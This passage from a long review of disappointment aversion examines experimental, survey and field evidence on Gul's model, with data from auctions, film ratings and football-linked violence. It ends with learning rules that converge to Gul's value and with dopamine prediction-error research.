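With exponential utility, at least half of these people show no disappointment aversion, and most of the others show very little. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the kink can partly reflect the curvature of utility. The 70% figure, which comes from power utility, is therefore weak evidence by itself. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt avoid the problem by using a ladder of amounts without assuming a particular utility function.

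The estimates for individuals err in both directions. One person usually chose the safe division when prices were close and put everything in the cheaper account otherwise. This looks like a strong kink with indifference to risk away from it, yet the estimated β was only 0.04. Another person spent nearly equal sums on the two accounts, as an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would, but a few odd choices led to an estimated β of 0.64. After reviewing everyone's choices, Choi and colleagues judged that their method was more likely to miss a kink than to indicate one that wasn't there.

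They also required β to be zero or more, so their method couldn't find an elation seeker. Such a person would avoid certainty. With logarithmic utility and a β of −1/2, she would always hold at least twice as many tokens in the cheaper account as in the other, even when the prices were almost equal. The estimation would give her a β of zero, so we can't tell how many of the 24 people without an estimated kink were elation seekers.

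Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2013) reanalyzed these data in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*. Choi and colleagues had chosen the parameters that brought predicted choices closest to actual ones. Halevy and colleagues instead chose the parameters whose ranking of options conflicted least with the ranking that people's choices revealed. With this method, departures from expected utility appeared more common and more pronounced than in the original analysis.

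Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a test that assumes no formula for utility and can allow for elation seeking. Expected utility does better when no formula is assumed. More than half of the people whose choices fit maximising some utility function also made choices that fit both expected utility and disappointment aversion. Expected utility is disappointment aversion with β equal to zero, so these people's choices give no reason to add an asymmetry.

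These results are compatible because a flexible utility function can explain choices that a simple one can't, so a person's choices may seem to require a kink under one test but not under another. The portfolio data are good evidence that people differ widely in how they handle risk, but weaker evidence about how many are disappointment averse. When the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, we also can't tell from these data whether a kink comes from disappointment or from probability weighting.

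### Working against a rival

Disappointment aversion should affect how hard people work for an uncertain prize, as well as which bets they take. Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, tested this by having pairs of people compete at moving sliders to the right place on a computer screen. The second person saw the first person's score before starting. Each point of difference between the scores changed the chance of winning by one percentage point.

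Under this rule, an extra point raises the second person's chance of winning by the same amount whether they are ahead or behind. An expected utility maximiser should therefore ignore the rival's score. The table shows the value of one more point in Gul's model, as a share of the prize.

| Current chance of winning | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.78% | 1% | 1.02% |
| 60% | 1.02% | 1% | 0.78% |

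A disappointment averse person has less reason to work when her rival has done well. A lower chance of winning lowers her expectations, so losing disappoints her less. An elation seeker has more reason to work when she is behind. Gill and Prowse's model, which uses the expected payout as the reference point, makes the same prediction.

They found that the second person tended to work less after the first scored highly. From these responses they estimated significant disappointment aversion on average, with differences between people. The design is clever because it rules out the most obvious reason to give up, that effort no longer makes much difference. But the contest has only two outcomes, so a person who underweights chances in a particular way would respond to her rival's score just as a disappointment-averse person would. A high score could also simply be demoralising.

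### What people compare the outcome with

None of these experiments shows that the reference point is the certainty equivalent. Sprenger (2015), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this by changing what people started with. Some considered swapping a gamble for various sure amounts, and others considered swapping a sure amount for various gambles.

Gul's model predicts that what people start with makes no difference, because each option has its own reference point. It does matter in the version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory where people already hold expectations when they choose. Suppose each dollar received adds one unit of utility, each dollar above what a person expected adds one more, and each dollar below it subtracts two. A person who expects an even chance of $100 or nothing will give it up for $50, its average value. Someone who expects a sure sum will swap it for the gamble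 only if the sum is below $40.

Sprenger found that people were more averse to risk when they started with a sure amount than when they started with a gamble. This is evidence against Gul's reference point, and against every other theory that derives the reference point only from the option being evaluated. It isn't evidence against the asymmetry itself, which Kőszegi and Rabin also assume.

Elation seekers complicate such tests. If a person adds the full size of a gain to an option's value but subtracts only half the size of a loss, she will keep a sure sum she starts with only if it is above about $57. She is therefore more willing to gamble when she starts with the sure sum than when she starts with the gamble, the opposite of what Sprenger found on average. In a group with equal numbers of elation seekers and disappointment-averse people, the average sure sum at which people swap would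 be about $49, close to the $50 they would accept if they started with the gamble. An experimenter who looked only at averages might conclude that expectations don't matter, even though they affect everyone in the group.

Lorenz Goette, Thomas Graeber, Alexandre Kellogg and Charles Sprenger raised this problem and designed experiments to address it. They first measured whether each participant was loss averse or gain-loving, meaning that gains counted for more than equal losses. They then changed what participants could expect. The two types responded differently, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts. So even a minority of gain-loving people can hide an effect of expectations when the two types are analysed together, and earlier experiments that found no such effect are less informative than they seemed.

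### Mixtures of lotteries

Betweenness gives a more direct test of Gul's model, because the model implies it for every value of β. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations of betweenness in 1994. But when Camerer and Ho allowed for random mistakes, disappointment aversion fitted their data about as well as prospect theory. Pavlo Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the recorded violations.

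Other comparisons of theories have also given mixed results. In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme found that disappointment aversion fitted their data poorly, and their estimates of β included both positive and negative values. Andrea Morone and Ulrich Schmidt later found that the theory predicted the prices people set on lotteries better than expected utility and several other theories.

Random errors are a less convincing explanation when people pay to mix. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked participants the same question several times in a row and told them about the repetition. Most participants gave different answers to at least some questions, and some were willing to pay for a coin toss to make the choice for them. Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let people choose any mixture of two lotteries, and many chose a mixture over either lottery by itself. Under betweenness, a person would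 choose a mixture only if she were indifferent between the two lotteries, and even then she should not pay for a coin toss.

Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, looked for a different kind of violation. Suppose one lottery gives a 10% chance of $150, and another gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200. Both otherwise pay nothing. If the worst prize in both lotteries rises from nothing to $90, the probabilities and the order of the prizes stay the same, so a person who follows expected utility or rank-dependent utility can't reverse her preference.

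Honda and Sun tested this in March 2024 with 150 people they recruited online. They scaled the prizes down proportionally and raised the worst prize in steps from $0 to $4. As the worst prize rose, 78 people (52%) switched from one lottery to the other.

Honda and Sun present this as evidence against expected utility and rank-dependent utility, but it is also a problem for Gul's model. For anyone with diminishing marginal utility and a β of zero or more, the value of both lotteries stays below the utility of $100 even when the worst prize is $90, so only the worst prize disappoints, and it has the same weight in both lotteries. The choice therefore depends on how a 10% chance of $150 compares with 5% chances of $100 and $200, not on the worst prize.

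In their own explanation, people have several utility functions and a fixed threshold determines which prizes disappoint. A person may be cautious when such prizes are unlikely but take risks when they are likely. The researchers tested this with a second set of choices, in which the worst prize was always nothing but its probability changed. Of those who had switched in the first set, 82% also switched in the second, compared with 39% of the others. Gul's model also allows switches in the second set, because when the chance of getting nothing is small, the reference point can be above the lower of the two good prizes. The 44 people who never switched, 29% of the total, may have been expected utility maximisers.

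The link between the two sets suggests that people weren't switching purely at random. But the two lotteries in each pair had the same average payout and differed mostly in a small chance of winning a few dollars more or less. Someone who found them about equally good might switch simply because she took the table as a cue to do so, and might do the same in the next one. A stronger test would start with one lottery clearly better for each person and check whether a higher worst prize could still reverse the choice.

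### Whether the common ratio effect is a preference

In the common ratio effect, people prefer a sure $3,000 to a gamble for $4,000 but switch to the gamble when both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values. This pattern fits a positive β in Gul's model. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that we may learn little about preferences from such switches.

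Random error is a problem because it can produce a common ratio effect even when nobody's preference has changed. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so mistakes become more likely. Suppose everybody in a group is an expected utility maximiser who prefers the sure $3,000, but errors lead 20% of them to choose the gamble. If the errors are normally distributed and stay the same size, about 42% will choose the larger prize once the chances are smaller.

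An experimenter can avoid this by asking for values instead of choices. A person might state what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two answers should be the same, apart from errors that average out. Under disappointment aversion with linear utility and a β of 1, they should be $2,667 and $3,111. McGranaghan and colleagues used paired valuations with 900 participants and found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect seems to show. Noise could account for the usual effect in the same participants' ordinary choices.

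This is serious evidence against a positive β in most people, because Gul's model predicts a sizeable gap between the two valuations. However, symmetric errors can bring such a group close to an even split but can't make a majority choose the gamble, and 65% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose the larger prize in the second pair. Preferences, a different kind of error, or something particular to those questions must account for some of that majority. A systematic preference could also be absent because disappointment averse people and elation seekers state gaps in opposite directions.

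### Lotteries priced below their worst prize

People sometimes offer less for a lottery than for its worst prize. Gul's model rules out this *uncertainty effect*, but Kőszegi and Rabin cited it in support of their theory.

In *Why are lotteries valued less?*, Newman and Mochon (2012) tested whether disappointment lowers the value people place on lotteries. They asked 221 people in an online panel how much they would pay for bookshop gift certificates. Some priced two certificates separately, and others priced a ticket with an even chance of either one. If the lottery loses value because the ticket holder may miss the better prize, that loss should disappear when the prizes are equally good.

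| Possible prizes | Lower or first certificate alone | Higher or second certificate alone | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or $100, same bookseller | $41 | $81 | $23 |
| $50 or $55, same bookseller | $44 | $48 | $13 |
| $50 from either of two booksellers | $40 | $40 | $14 |

The effect persisted in all three cases. To produce these average prices, k, the extra weight on disappointment in Bell's formula, would have to be about 3.8 for the first lottery and about 32 for the second. No value would work for the third, where the average prices of the two certificates were the same. Some people may have had a favourite bookseller, but that could hardly explain a discount of $26 on a $50 certificate.

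Newman and Mochon also asked about an airline voucher, in case people disliked the word "lottery". People offered an average of $249 for a coach ticket, but only $181 for one with an even chance of a free upgrade to first class. They conclude that uncertainty itself makes an option less attractive.

The answers were hypothetical, and some people may have suspected a catch or misread the offer. But Newman and Mochon point to earlier studies that found the effect with real stakes and among people who understood the instructions. Whatever causes the effect, disappointment explains it poorly, so it doesn't support the strong disappointment aversion that Kőszegi and Rabin used it to defend.

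A general dislike of uncertainty could also distort measurements of β. Suppose a person has linear utility and feels no disappointment, but takes $10 off the value of any gamble because it is a gamble. She prices an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40, and an experimenter who assumed Gul's model would give her a β of 0.5. Comparing two risky options avoids this problem, since the discount applies to both. In the questions about years of life that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt analysed, both treatments were risky, and β still rose steeply with the chance of the better outcome. A general dislike of gambles can't explain that rise, but disappointment that grows with expectations could, and so could distorted probabilities.

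## Felt disappointment and elation, and behaviour outside the laboratory

Choices alone can't show whether a cautious person dreads disappointment, so psychologists have let people win or lose and then asked them how they feel.

### Ratings after a gamble

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) showed 67 Berkeley students a series of gambles drawn as pie charts. A pointer spun and stopped on one outcome, and the students rated their feelings about the result from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). The students hadn't chosen the gambles, so they had no rejected option to regret. They believed they were playing for real money, although everyone received $6 in the end.

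Surprise made feelings stronger on both sides.

| Outcome | Rating when it was likely | Rating when it was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Win $56.70 | 36 | 46 |
| Lose $56.70 | −35 | −45 |

An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70. Their pleasure also depended on the outcome they missed. In a second experiment, 47 students rated a win of $8 at 26 when they could have lost $32, but at 0 when they could have won $32. They rated a loss of $8 at 3 when they could have lost $32, so a small loss could feel slightly better than a win of the same size.

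Mellers and colleagues explain the ratings with a formula. If a gamble gives outcome a when it could have given b, the feeling depends on

u(a) + (1 − s(a)) g(u(a) − u(b))

where s(a) is the probability the person attached to a, and g turns the gap between the two utilities into elation or disappointment. If g is proportional to the gap, this is Bell's formula.

In the second experiment, though, the size of the gap made little difference, and people reacted mostly to whether they had received the better or the worse outcome. The best-fitting g therefore had only two values, 29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse, on a scale where $32 has a utility of 32. Disappointment was about 1.4 times as strong as elation. In gambles with three outcomes, the values were 8 and −15, a ratio of about 1.9.

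This is a comparison of both sides of the reference point, and it favours disappointment. The difference is modest, however, and it comes from a fitted model. The raw ratings of equal wins and losses nearly cancel, as the table shows. The two fixed values also don't fit Bell's and Gul's assumption that disappointment grows in proportion to the shortfall. (When people received nothing, their disappointment did grow with the prize they had missed.)

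The same students also chose between pairs of gambles, about three days before or after they rated their feelings. Mellers and colleagues took the probability-weighted average of the feelings their formula predicted for each gamble, and assumed people would pick the gamble with the better average. These predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual choices, compared with 0.20 for a rule of avoiding the gamble with the worst possible feeling.

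Expected feelings predict choices mostly because they depend on utility. If elation and disappointment were equally strong, they would cancel in the average, and someone who maximised expected feelings would choose as an expected utility maximiser does. With values of 29 for elation and −41 for disappointment, the asymmetry lowers the value of an even gamble by only 3 units of utility. When Mellers and colleagues removed the influence of expected utility, the correlation between expected feelings and choices fell to 0.26.

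### Feelings about the starting point

To compare the pain of a shortfall with the pleasure of an excess, we need to know how the person felt about the reference point. Jonathan Berman and Barbara Mellers asked 151 people to imagine a coin toss for $200 and rate their feelings on a scale from −5 to 5. On average, people felt 1.34 before considering the bet, and expected to feel 4.26 if they won and −3.54 if they lost. Losing would therefore lower their mood by 4.88, while winning would raise it by only 2.92, even though the rating for winning was further from zero.

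Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, then varied the starting point. Some participants imagined a good salary, commute or city, and others imagined a bad one. Both groups rated equal changes for the better and for the worse.

| Starting point and size of change | Fall in rating after a change for the worse | Rise after a change for the better |
|---|---|---|
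| Salary of $60,000, ±$10,000 | 3.88 | 1.56 |
| Salary of $20,000, ±$10,000 | 1.49 | 4.55 |
| Commute of 20 minutes, ±20 minutes | 4.24 | 2.22 |
| Commute of 40 minutes, ±20 minutes | 2.02 | 3.74 |
| City safer than 70% of US cities, ±20 points | 4.54 | 1.01 |
| City safer than 30% of US cities, ±20 points | 2.91 | 3.97 |

People felt more pain when they started from something good, and more pleasure when they started from something bad. The same pattern held for expectations. People who felt good about the course grade they expected reacted more strongly to a lower grade, while those who felt bad about it reacted more strongly to a higher one.

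If these ratings measure the weights people use in choices, β should be positive for pleasant prospects and negative for unpleasant ones, but Gul's model has a single β for both. This change of sign would fit the earlier estimates from choices, in which most students were disappointment averse about money gains but not about losses.

I doubt that the ratings establish this much. Someone who starts at 2.97 on a scale that ends at 5 has about 2 points of room above and 8 below. Mellers, Yin and Berman reply that the average ratings never reached the ends of the scale, but people may compress their answers well before they get there. When the researchers asked other participants which of the two changes would feel stronger, 58% to 82% chose the change for the worse at every starting point, good or bad. So both methods showed more pain than pleasure from a good starting point, but only the rating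 scale showed more pleasure than pain from a bad one.

### Do the feelings come before the choice?

Mellers and Yin connect these ratings to choices between a sure option and a gamble. Their three studies had 776, 630 and 1,200 participants, who considered jobs, a disease outbreak and even bets for $5 to $500. In each study, 80% of the people who felt good about the sure option chose it. Of those who felt bad about it, 56%, 41% and 36% chose it in the three studies respectively.

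Mellers and Yin also report that people who felt good about the sure option were usually loss averse. In the study of even bets, this was true of 91% of those who felt good about turning the bet down and of nobody who felt bad about it. This is less informative than it seems, because much of the link follows arithmetically from how Mellers and Yin define loss aversion. They call someone loss averse if her rating of the sure option is further from her rating of losing than from her rating of winning. If she rates winning at 4 and losing at −4, any positive rating of the sure option makes her loss averse, and any negative rating makes her the opposite.

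Their theory accounts for 85%, 83% and 78% of people's choices in the three studies, compared with 74%, 73% and 59% for prospect theory. But it relies partly on people's ratings of how they would feel about accepting each option, and they gave these ratings after they had chosen. Someone who has just turned down a bet will probably say that turning it down feels good. The 1997 experiments are better evidence that feelings predict choices, because students rated their feelings and made their choices days apart, and some did the ratings first.

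### Dread and savouring

Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, compare the dread and savouring people feel before a result with the displeasure and pleasure they feel afterwards. They use 125,026 yearly interviews with 13,969 people in Britain. Respondents said whether they were financially better off, worse off or about the same as a year before, and which of these they expected a year later. They also completed a questionnaire about their psychological well-being, scored from 0 to 36.

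Dawson and Johnson estimate how much a person's well-being differed from its level in years when she reported or expected no change.

| | Worse off | Better off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for the coming year | −0.58 | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Experienced over the past year | −1.06 | +0.52 | 2.0 |

If a loss feels about twice as strong as a gain when it arrives, the rest of the sixfold gap suggests that dread is about three times as strong as savouring. Dawson and Johnson suggest that savouring is weaker because people are impatient for good things, which makes the wait partly unpleasant.

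The ratio of six is very imprecise because the effect of savouring is close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.03 to 0.16, which alone would allow ratios from about 4 to 22. The questions also record only the direction of a change. If people who expected to be worse off had larger changes in mind than people who expected to be better off, dread would look stronger than savouring even if a pound lost and a pound gained had equal effects. Dawson and Johnson adjust for changes in people's circumstances, but this may only partly solve the problem.

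The study compares both sides of a reference point. Because that point is the person's present or past finances, the results bear more directly on loss aversion than on disappointment aversion.

Dread can still make people avoid risks. Suppose a person faces a coin toss that wins or loses her $100, and each dollar at stake brings the equivalent of 5 cents of savouring or 10 cents of dread for every week she waits. If she weights the win and the loss equally when they arrive, an immediate toss is worth nothing to her. A toss three weeks away is worth −$7.50, and one ten weeks away is worth −$25.

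In the British data, this connection is weak. Among 6,839 people who rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 10, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between dread and savouring went with a rating 0.13 points lower. The difference fell to 0.09 after Dawson and Johnson adjusted for how strongly people reacted to actual losses and gains, and to 0.03, which was not statistically significant, after they also adjusted for personality. Neuroticism, a tendency towards frequent negative emotions, accounted for most of the second drop. The data can't show whether neurotic people avoid risk because they feel more dread. If they do, adjusting for neuroticism removes part of the effect that Dawson and Johnson want to measure.

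People with a larger gap were also less patient, even after the adjustment for personality. That fits the idea that they want to shorten the wait, but the survey's patience questions were about diet, spending and hard work, not about waiting for risky results.

### Missed and beaten expectations about life

*Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* (Bertoni and Corazzini, 2018) comes closer to measuring disappointment because it uses data on what people expected. A German survey asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and to predict their rating five years later. Bertoni and Corazzini compared the predictions with the later ratings for 13,431 people. Satisfaction was lower than predicted in 43% of cases, higher in 31% and as predicted in 26%.

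A year after an outcome fell short of their prediction, people were 0.071 points less satisfied than they were after an accurate prediction. After an outcome exceeded their prediction, they were 0.016 points more satisfied, which is not statistically different from zero. The difference in size between the two effects was statistically significant. The researchers compared each person with herself at other times and adjusted for changes such as unemployment, divorce and disability.

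Bertoni and Corazzini explain this result by suggesting that people adjust their expectations. People who did better than they had predicted raised their next prediction by 0.47 points, which the two researchers suspect cancelled the benefit. But people who did worse than they had predicted lowered their next prediction by more, 0.64 points, which should have reduced the effect of the disappointment. Adjustment alone would therefore make the effect of disappointment weaker than that of elation, so some other asymmetry is needed to explain the result.

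Something other than disappointment may explain that asymmetry. Bertoni and Corazzini acknowledge that bad events they couldn't observe may last longer than good ones. An illness, for example, could cause someone to miss her prediction one year and still make her unhappy the next. The effect is also small, at about 4% of the usual spread in life satisfaction. The study examines both disappointment and elation and finds the expected asymmetry, but it is only moderate evidence that disappointment is the cause.

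### Bidders who thought they were winning

Field studies often examine only disappointment or only elation. *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2022) studies an online marketplace where some auctions also have a fixed "Buy-It-Now" price. If another shopper pays that price, the auction ends abruptly and the site cancels all standing bids. Newcomers were 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace for each extra day they had been in the lead when this happened.

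Backus and colleagues attribute this to disappointment aversion. They argue that the longer bidders lead, the more they expect to win, so losing is a bigger shock. The abrupt ending supports this explanation, because bidders can't lower their hopes gradually as rivals overtake them. But a longer lead also means more time wasted, which could annoy a newcomer who had never expected to win.

Even if disappointment is the whole explanation, the result doesn't show that it counts for more than elation. A person who weighted the two equally would also be more disappointed after a longer lead. To test for an asymmetry, we would need to know how much more likely newcomers are to stay after an unexpected win. That comparison would be difficult because a winner gets the item as well as the surprise.

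### Films after an Oscar nomination

An Oscar nomination raises expectations of a film without changing the film. In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Michelangelo Rossi and Felix Schleef use this to study ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, from 1995 to 2019. According to HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026), their data include 427 nominated films, whose average rating fell from 3.841 stars before the nominations to 3.697 afterwards.

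Part of that fall may come from a change in the audience, since a nomination attracts people who would not otherwise have watched the film. Rossi and Schleef therefore trained an algorithm on users' activity before the nominations to match people with similar tastes, and compared those who rated a film before its nomination with those who rated it afterwards. The later users gave significantly lower ratings, especially if they had rated few films before. Ratings on IMDb, a larger film site, fell more sharply. The researchers also analysed what users wrote, and concluded that disappointment explained the fall better than lack of interest, worse viewing conditions or snobbery about popular films.

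The size of the effect is less clear. HEC Paris puts it at 0.144 stars, which is exactly the raw difference between the two averages. Rossi and Schleef say the effect among matched users is more than 7% of the gap that already existed between nominated and other films. If 0.144 stars were only a little over 7% of that gap, the other films would have to average less than two stars, which is hard to believe. The effect among matched users is probably much smaller than 0.144 stars.

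This study, too, shows what happens when expectations rise, not whether disappointment outweighs elation. Suppose a viewer expects a film to be worth three stars and is pleasantly surprised to find it worth four. If a nomination had raised her expectation to three and a half, the surprise would have been half as large, and she might have given the film a lower rating without being disappointed.

Rossi and Schleef's data might allow a test of the asymmetry. If shortfalls weigh more than excesses, a nomination should lower ratings more among people whose tastes suggest the film will fall short of their expectations than among people likely to love it anyway.

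### Upset losses and upset wins

In 2011, David Card and Gordon Dahl compared the effects of good and bad surprises by linking police reports of family violence on Sundays to the results of professional American football games. They used betting odds to measure what local fans expected. When the home team lost a game it had been favoured to win by four or more points, violence at home by men against wives and girlfriends rose by about 10%. Losing a game expected to be close had little effect, as did winning a game the team had been expected to lose.

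The difference between the effects of expected and unexpected losses is strong evidence that people respond to the gap between a result and their expectations. The increase was concentrated around the end of the game, which makes other causes less likely. Card and Dahl found no sign that the half-time score changed the reference point, whereas the newcomers in the auctions seem to have adjusted theirs over a few days. Three hours may be too short for fans to give up their initial expectation.

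Card and Dahl interpret the missing effect of upset wins as an asymmetry between gains and losses. This is reasonable, but violence is a poor measure of elation. Anger can lead directly to violence, while delight doesn't necessarily make a fan less violent than usual. Fans could feel surprise wins and surprise losses equally strongly and still produce this pattern.

### When a feeling should affect a choice

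Someone who feels disappointment more strongly than elation has a reason to weight shortfalls more heavily. But when she chooses, she can only predict how she will feel, and she may be wrong.

Deborah Kermer and colleagues found in 2006 that people expected losses to affect them much more than gains, but that the actual effects were closer to equal. But in Dawson and Johnson's survey data, becoming worse off had twice the effect of becoming better off, even after the change had happened. Bertoni and Corazzini cite similar findings by Christopher Boyce and colleagues, who concluded that loss aversion is more than an error in predicting feelings.

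Both findings can be right, because a lost bet in a laboratory is easy to forget, while a fall in income reduces what a person can afford every month. Diminishing marginal utility also means that a fall in income harms a person more than an equal rise helps, so feelings about gains and losses need not explain all of the asymmetry in the surveys.

People who mispredict their disappointment or elation can make bad choices. Suppose someone who values every dollar equally has an even chance of $100 or nothing. She expects disappointment to make shortfalls count double, so she uses a β of 1 and values the bet at $33. If a β of 0.2 matches what she will actually feel, the bet is worth about $45 to her, and selling it for $35 would be a mistake. Similarly, an elation seeker who overestimates the thrill of winning can overvalue a bet.

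People also have little reason to give up much money to avoid disappointment that fades within hours, even if it is intense, but they have more reason if they would brood over it for months. The ratings in Mellers and colleagues' experiments measure feelings just after the pointer stops, not how long they last. Psychologists have found that people are good at predicting whether they will feel good or bad but worse at predicting how strongly and for how long.

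Dread is harder to dismiss as a prediction error, because a person can feel it throughout the wait even if the result turns out well. If she knows from experience that she will spend three months worrying about a risky investment, she has a good reason to avoid it, even if she would soon get over losing the money.

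## How learning from surprises can produce the asymmetry

A person could learn by trial and error to value acts as Gul's model predicts, if bad surprises changed her estimates more than good ones did. She wouldn't have to foresee her disappointment or solve Gul's equation.

### An estimate that moves with each result

Suppose she faces act X repeatedly and keeps a running estimate of what it is worth. After each result she works out the *prediction error*, which is the utility she received minus her estimate, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. If her estimate is 50 and the result is 60, moving a tenth of the way gives a new estimate of 51. If she moves by the same fraction after good and bad surprises, the estimate settles near X's average utility of 60.

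Bellini and colleagues study a rule in which the fraction depends on the direction of the surprise. If V is the current estimate, U the next result and α the step size, the new estimate is

- V + α(U − V) if U is at or above V;
- V + (1 + β)α(U − V) if U is below V.

Someone who moves 10% of the way after good surprises and 20% after bad ones therefore has a β of 1. Someone who moves 1% and 2% of the way also has a β of 1 but learns more slowly. The table shows how one more result changes three different estimates of X when α is 0.1 and β is 1.

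| Estimate before | After a 0 | After a 60 | After a 120 | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 33 | 39 | 32 |
| 45 | 36 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 48 | 60 | 66 | 58 |

The estimate tends to rise from 30 and fall from 60. The upward and downward moves balance at 45, where the two upward gaps add up to 15 + 75 = 90 and the downward gap of 45, counted twice, is also 90. Gul's value is defined by this same balance between expected elation and expected disappointment. With β at −1/2, the moves balance at 75.

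Each result still knocks the estimate away from 45, so a balance on average isn't enough to make it settle there. Bellini and colleagues prove that it converges to Gul's value with probability 1, from any starting point and for any β above −1, under two assumptions. The results must be independent draws from one bounded distribution, and the step sizes must be positive and satisfy

Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞

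The first condition on the steps lets the estimate move as far as it needs to. If the steps started at 0.1 and halved every time, they would add up to only 0.2, and an estimate of X that began at 0 could never rise above 24. The second condition makes the effect of luck die out. With a fixed step of 0.5, a single outcome of 0 would reduce an estimate of 45 to 0, however long she had been learning. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

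The proof tracks the squared distance between the estimate and Gul's value. On average, each update moves the estimate towards that value, and the move is larger when the estimate is further away. Randomness adds at most a constant times α_t² to the squared distance at each update, and these additions have a finite total. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the average movement towards Gul's value is enough to shrink the distance to zero despite these additions.

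The theorem weakens the objection that people cannot solve a circular equation in their heads. A learner uses her current estimate as the reference point, and she never needs to know the probabilities or sort the outcomes.

### Which values a learner can reach

In *Reference Points and Learning*, Beggs (2021) allows a learner's reactions to surprises not to be proportional to their size. Her estimate then settles where her average reaction is zero. Beggs shows that the values she can learn this way are the certainty equivalents of preferences that satisfy betweenness, including Gul's. She can't learn those of rank-dependent utility because she reacts to one result at a time, and the weight that rank-dependent utility gives to an outcome of 60 depends on her chance of getting something better, which she can't determine from that result alone.

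This is an argument for betweenness that doesn't rely on axioms about rationality. But some people in experiments pay to mix lotteries, which violates betweenness, so simple learning of this kind can't fully explain their choices.

Beggs also considers rewards that arrive over time. The learner keeps an estimate for each situation and compares it with the reward she receives there plus her discounted estimate for the next situation. Under some further conditions, she comes to value each situation at its immediate reward plus the certainty equivalent of what follows. Apart from discounting, these are the values that Dillenberger's decision makers reach by working backwards. A learner with a positive β will therefore also come to value an act less when she learns its outcome gradually.

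When people choose what to try, Beggs's result requires them to keep experimenting with every action. If they don't, even someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises can look disappointment averse. For example, someone with a β of 0 might estimate X at 52 and have the option of a sure 50. If she tries X, gets 0 and moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards that outcome, it falls to 46.8. She may then always take the sure 50 and never discover that X averages 60.

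### Dopamine and prediction errors

The learning rule resembles the activity neuroscientists have recorded in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, review recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. When the expected juice didn't arrive, they fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due. Schultz and colleagues connected this pattern with temporal difference learning, an algorithm that computer scientists had developed for predicting future rewards.

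Dopamine neurons respond to a reward relative to a reference point, the predicted amount. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the same reward raises their firing if it is more than predicted and lowers it if it is less. The response also adapts to the spread of possible rewards, so the better reward in a pair produced the same burst across different pairs, even though its size differed tenfold between them. If this rescaling affected good and bad surprises equally, it would change how fast an estimate moves but not where it settles.

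*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 preprint, supports the basic calculation by tracing it in mice to a loop between dopamine neurons and cells in the striatum, the brain region that receives much of those neurons' output. Kauê Costa, a psychologist quoted in The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, took the result to suggest that reward learning needn't involve higher-order computation.

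A prediction error alone does not determine β, which depends on whether bad surprises have more effect than good ones. Evidence that dopamine influences this balance comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), tested 30 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age, education and estimated verbal IQ. Patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes, and patients on dopamine medication learned better from good ones. Under the rule, the medication would lower β, perhaps from above zero to below it. β would then depend partly on brain chemistry and could change within a day. However, the study measured learning, not what patients would pay for a gamble.

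Beggs cites a 2012 brain-imaging study by Yael Niv and colleagues that separates unequal learning from diminishing marginal utility. A learning rule that gave more weight to bad surprises than to good ones fitted the data better than a rule that weighted them equally, with or without a curved utility function.

Dopamine may do more than adjust values, however. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (*Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, 2025) is about dopamine's role in learning associations that go beyond value. If a drug also alters that learning, a change in β can't explain all of the drug's effect on what people learn.

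### Many estimates at once

A brain might hold several estimates of the same reward. Researchers in machine learning have found that programs learn better, sometimes by a factor of two or more, if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way is to run many copies of the learning rule with different values of β. Each copy settles at a different expectile, and together the expectiles describe the distribution of rewards.

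Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this arrangement in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. If all dopamine neurons shared one estimate, they should all switch from reduced to increased firing at about the same amount. Instead, some switched between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than normal and 10 fired significantly less. Neurons responded in opposite directions to the same reward even within a single mouse.

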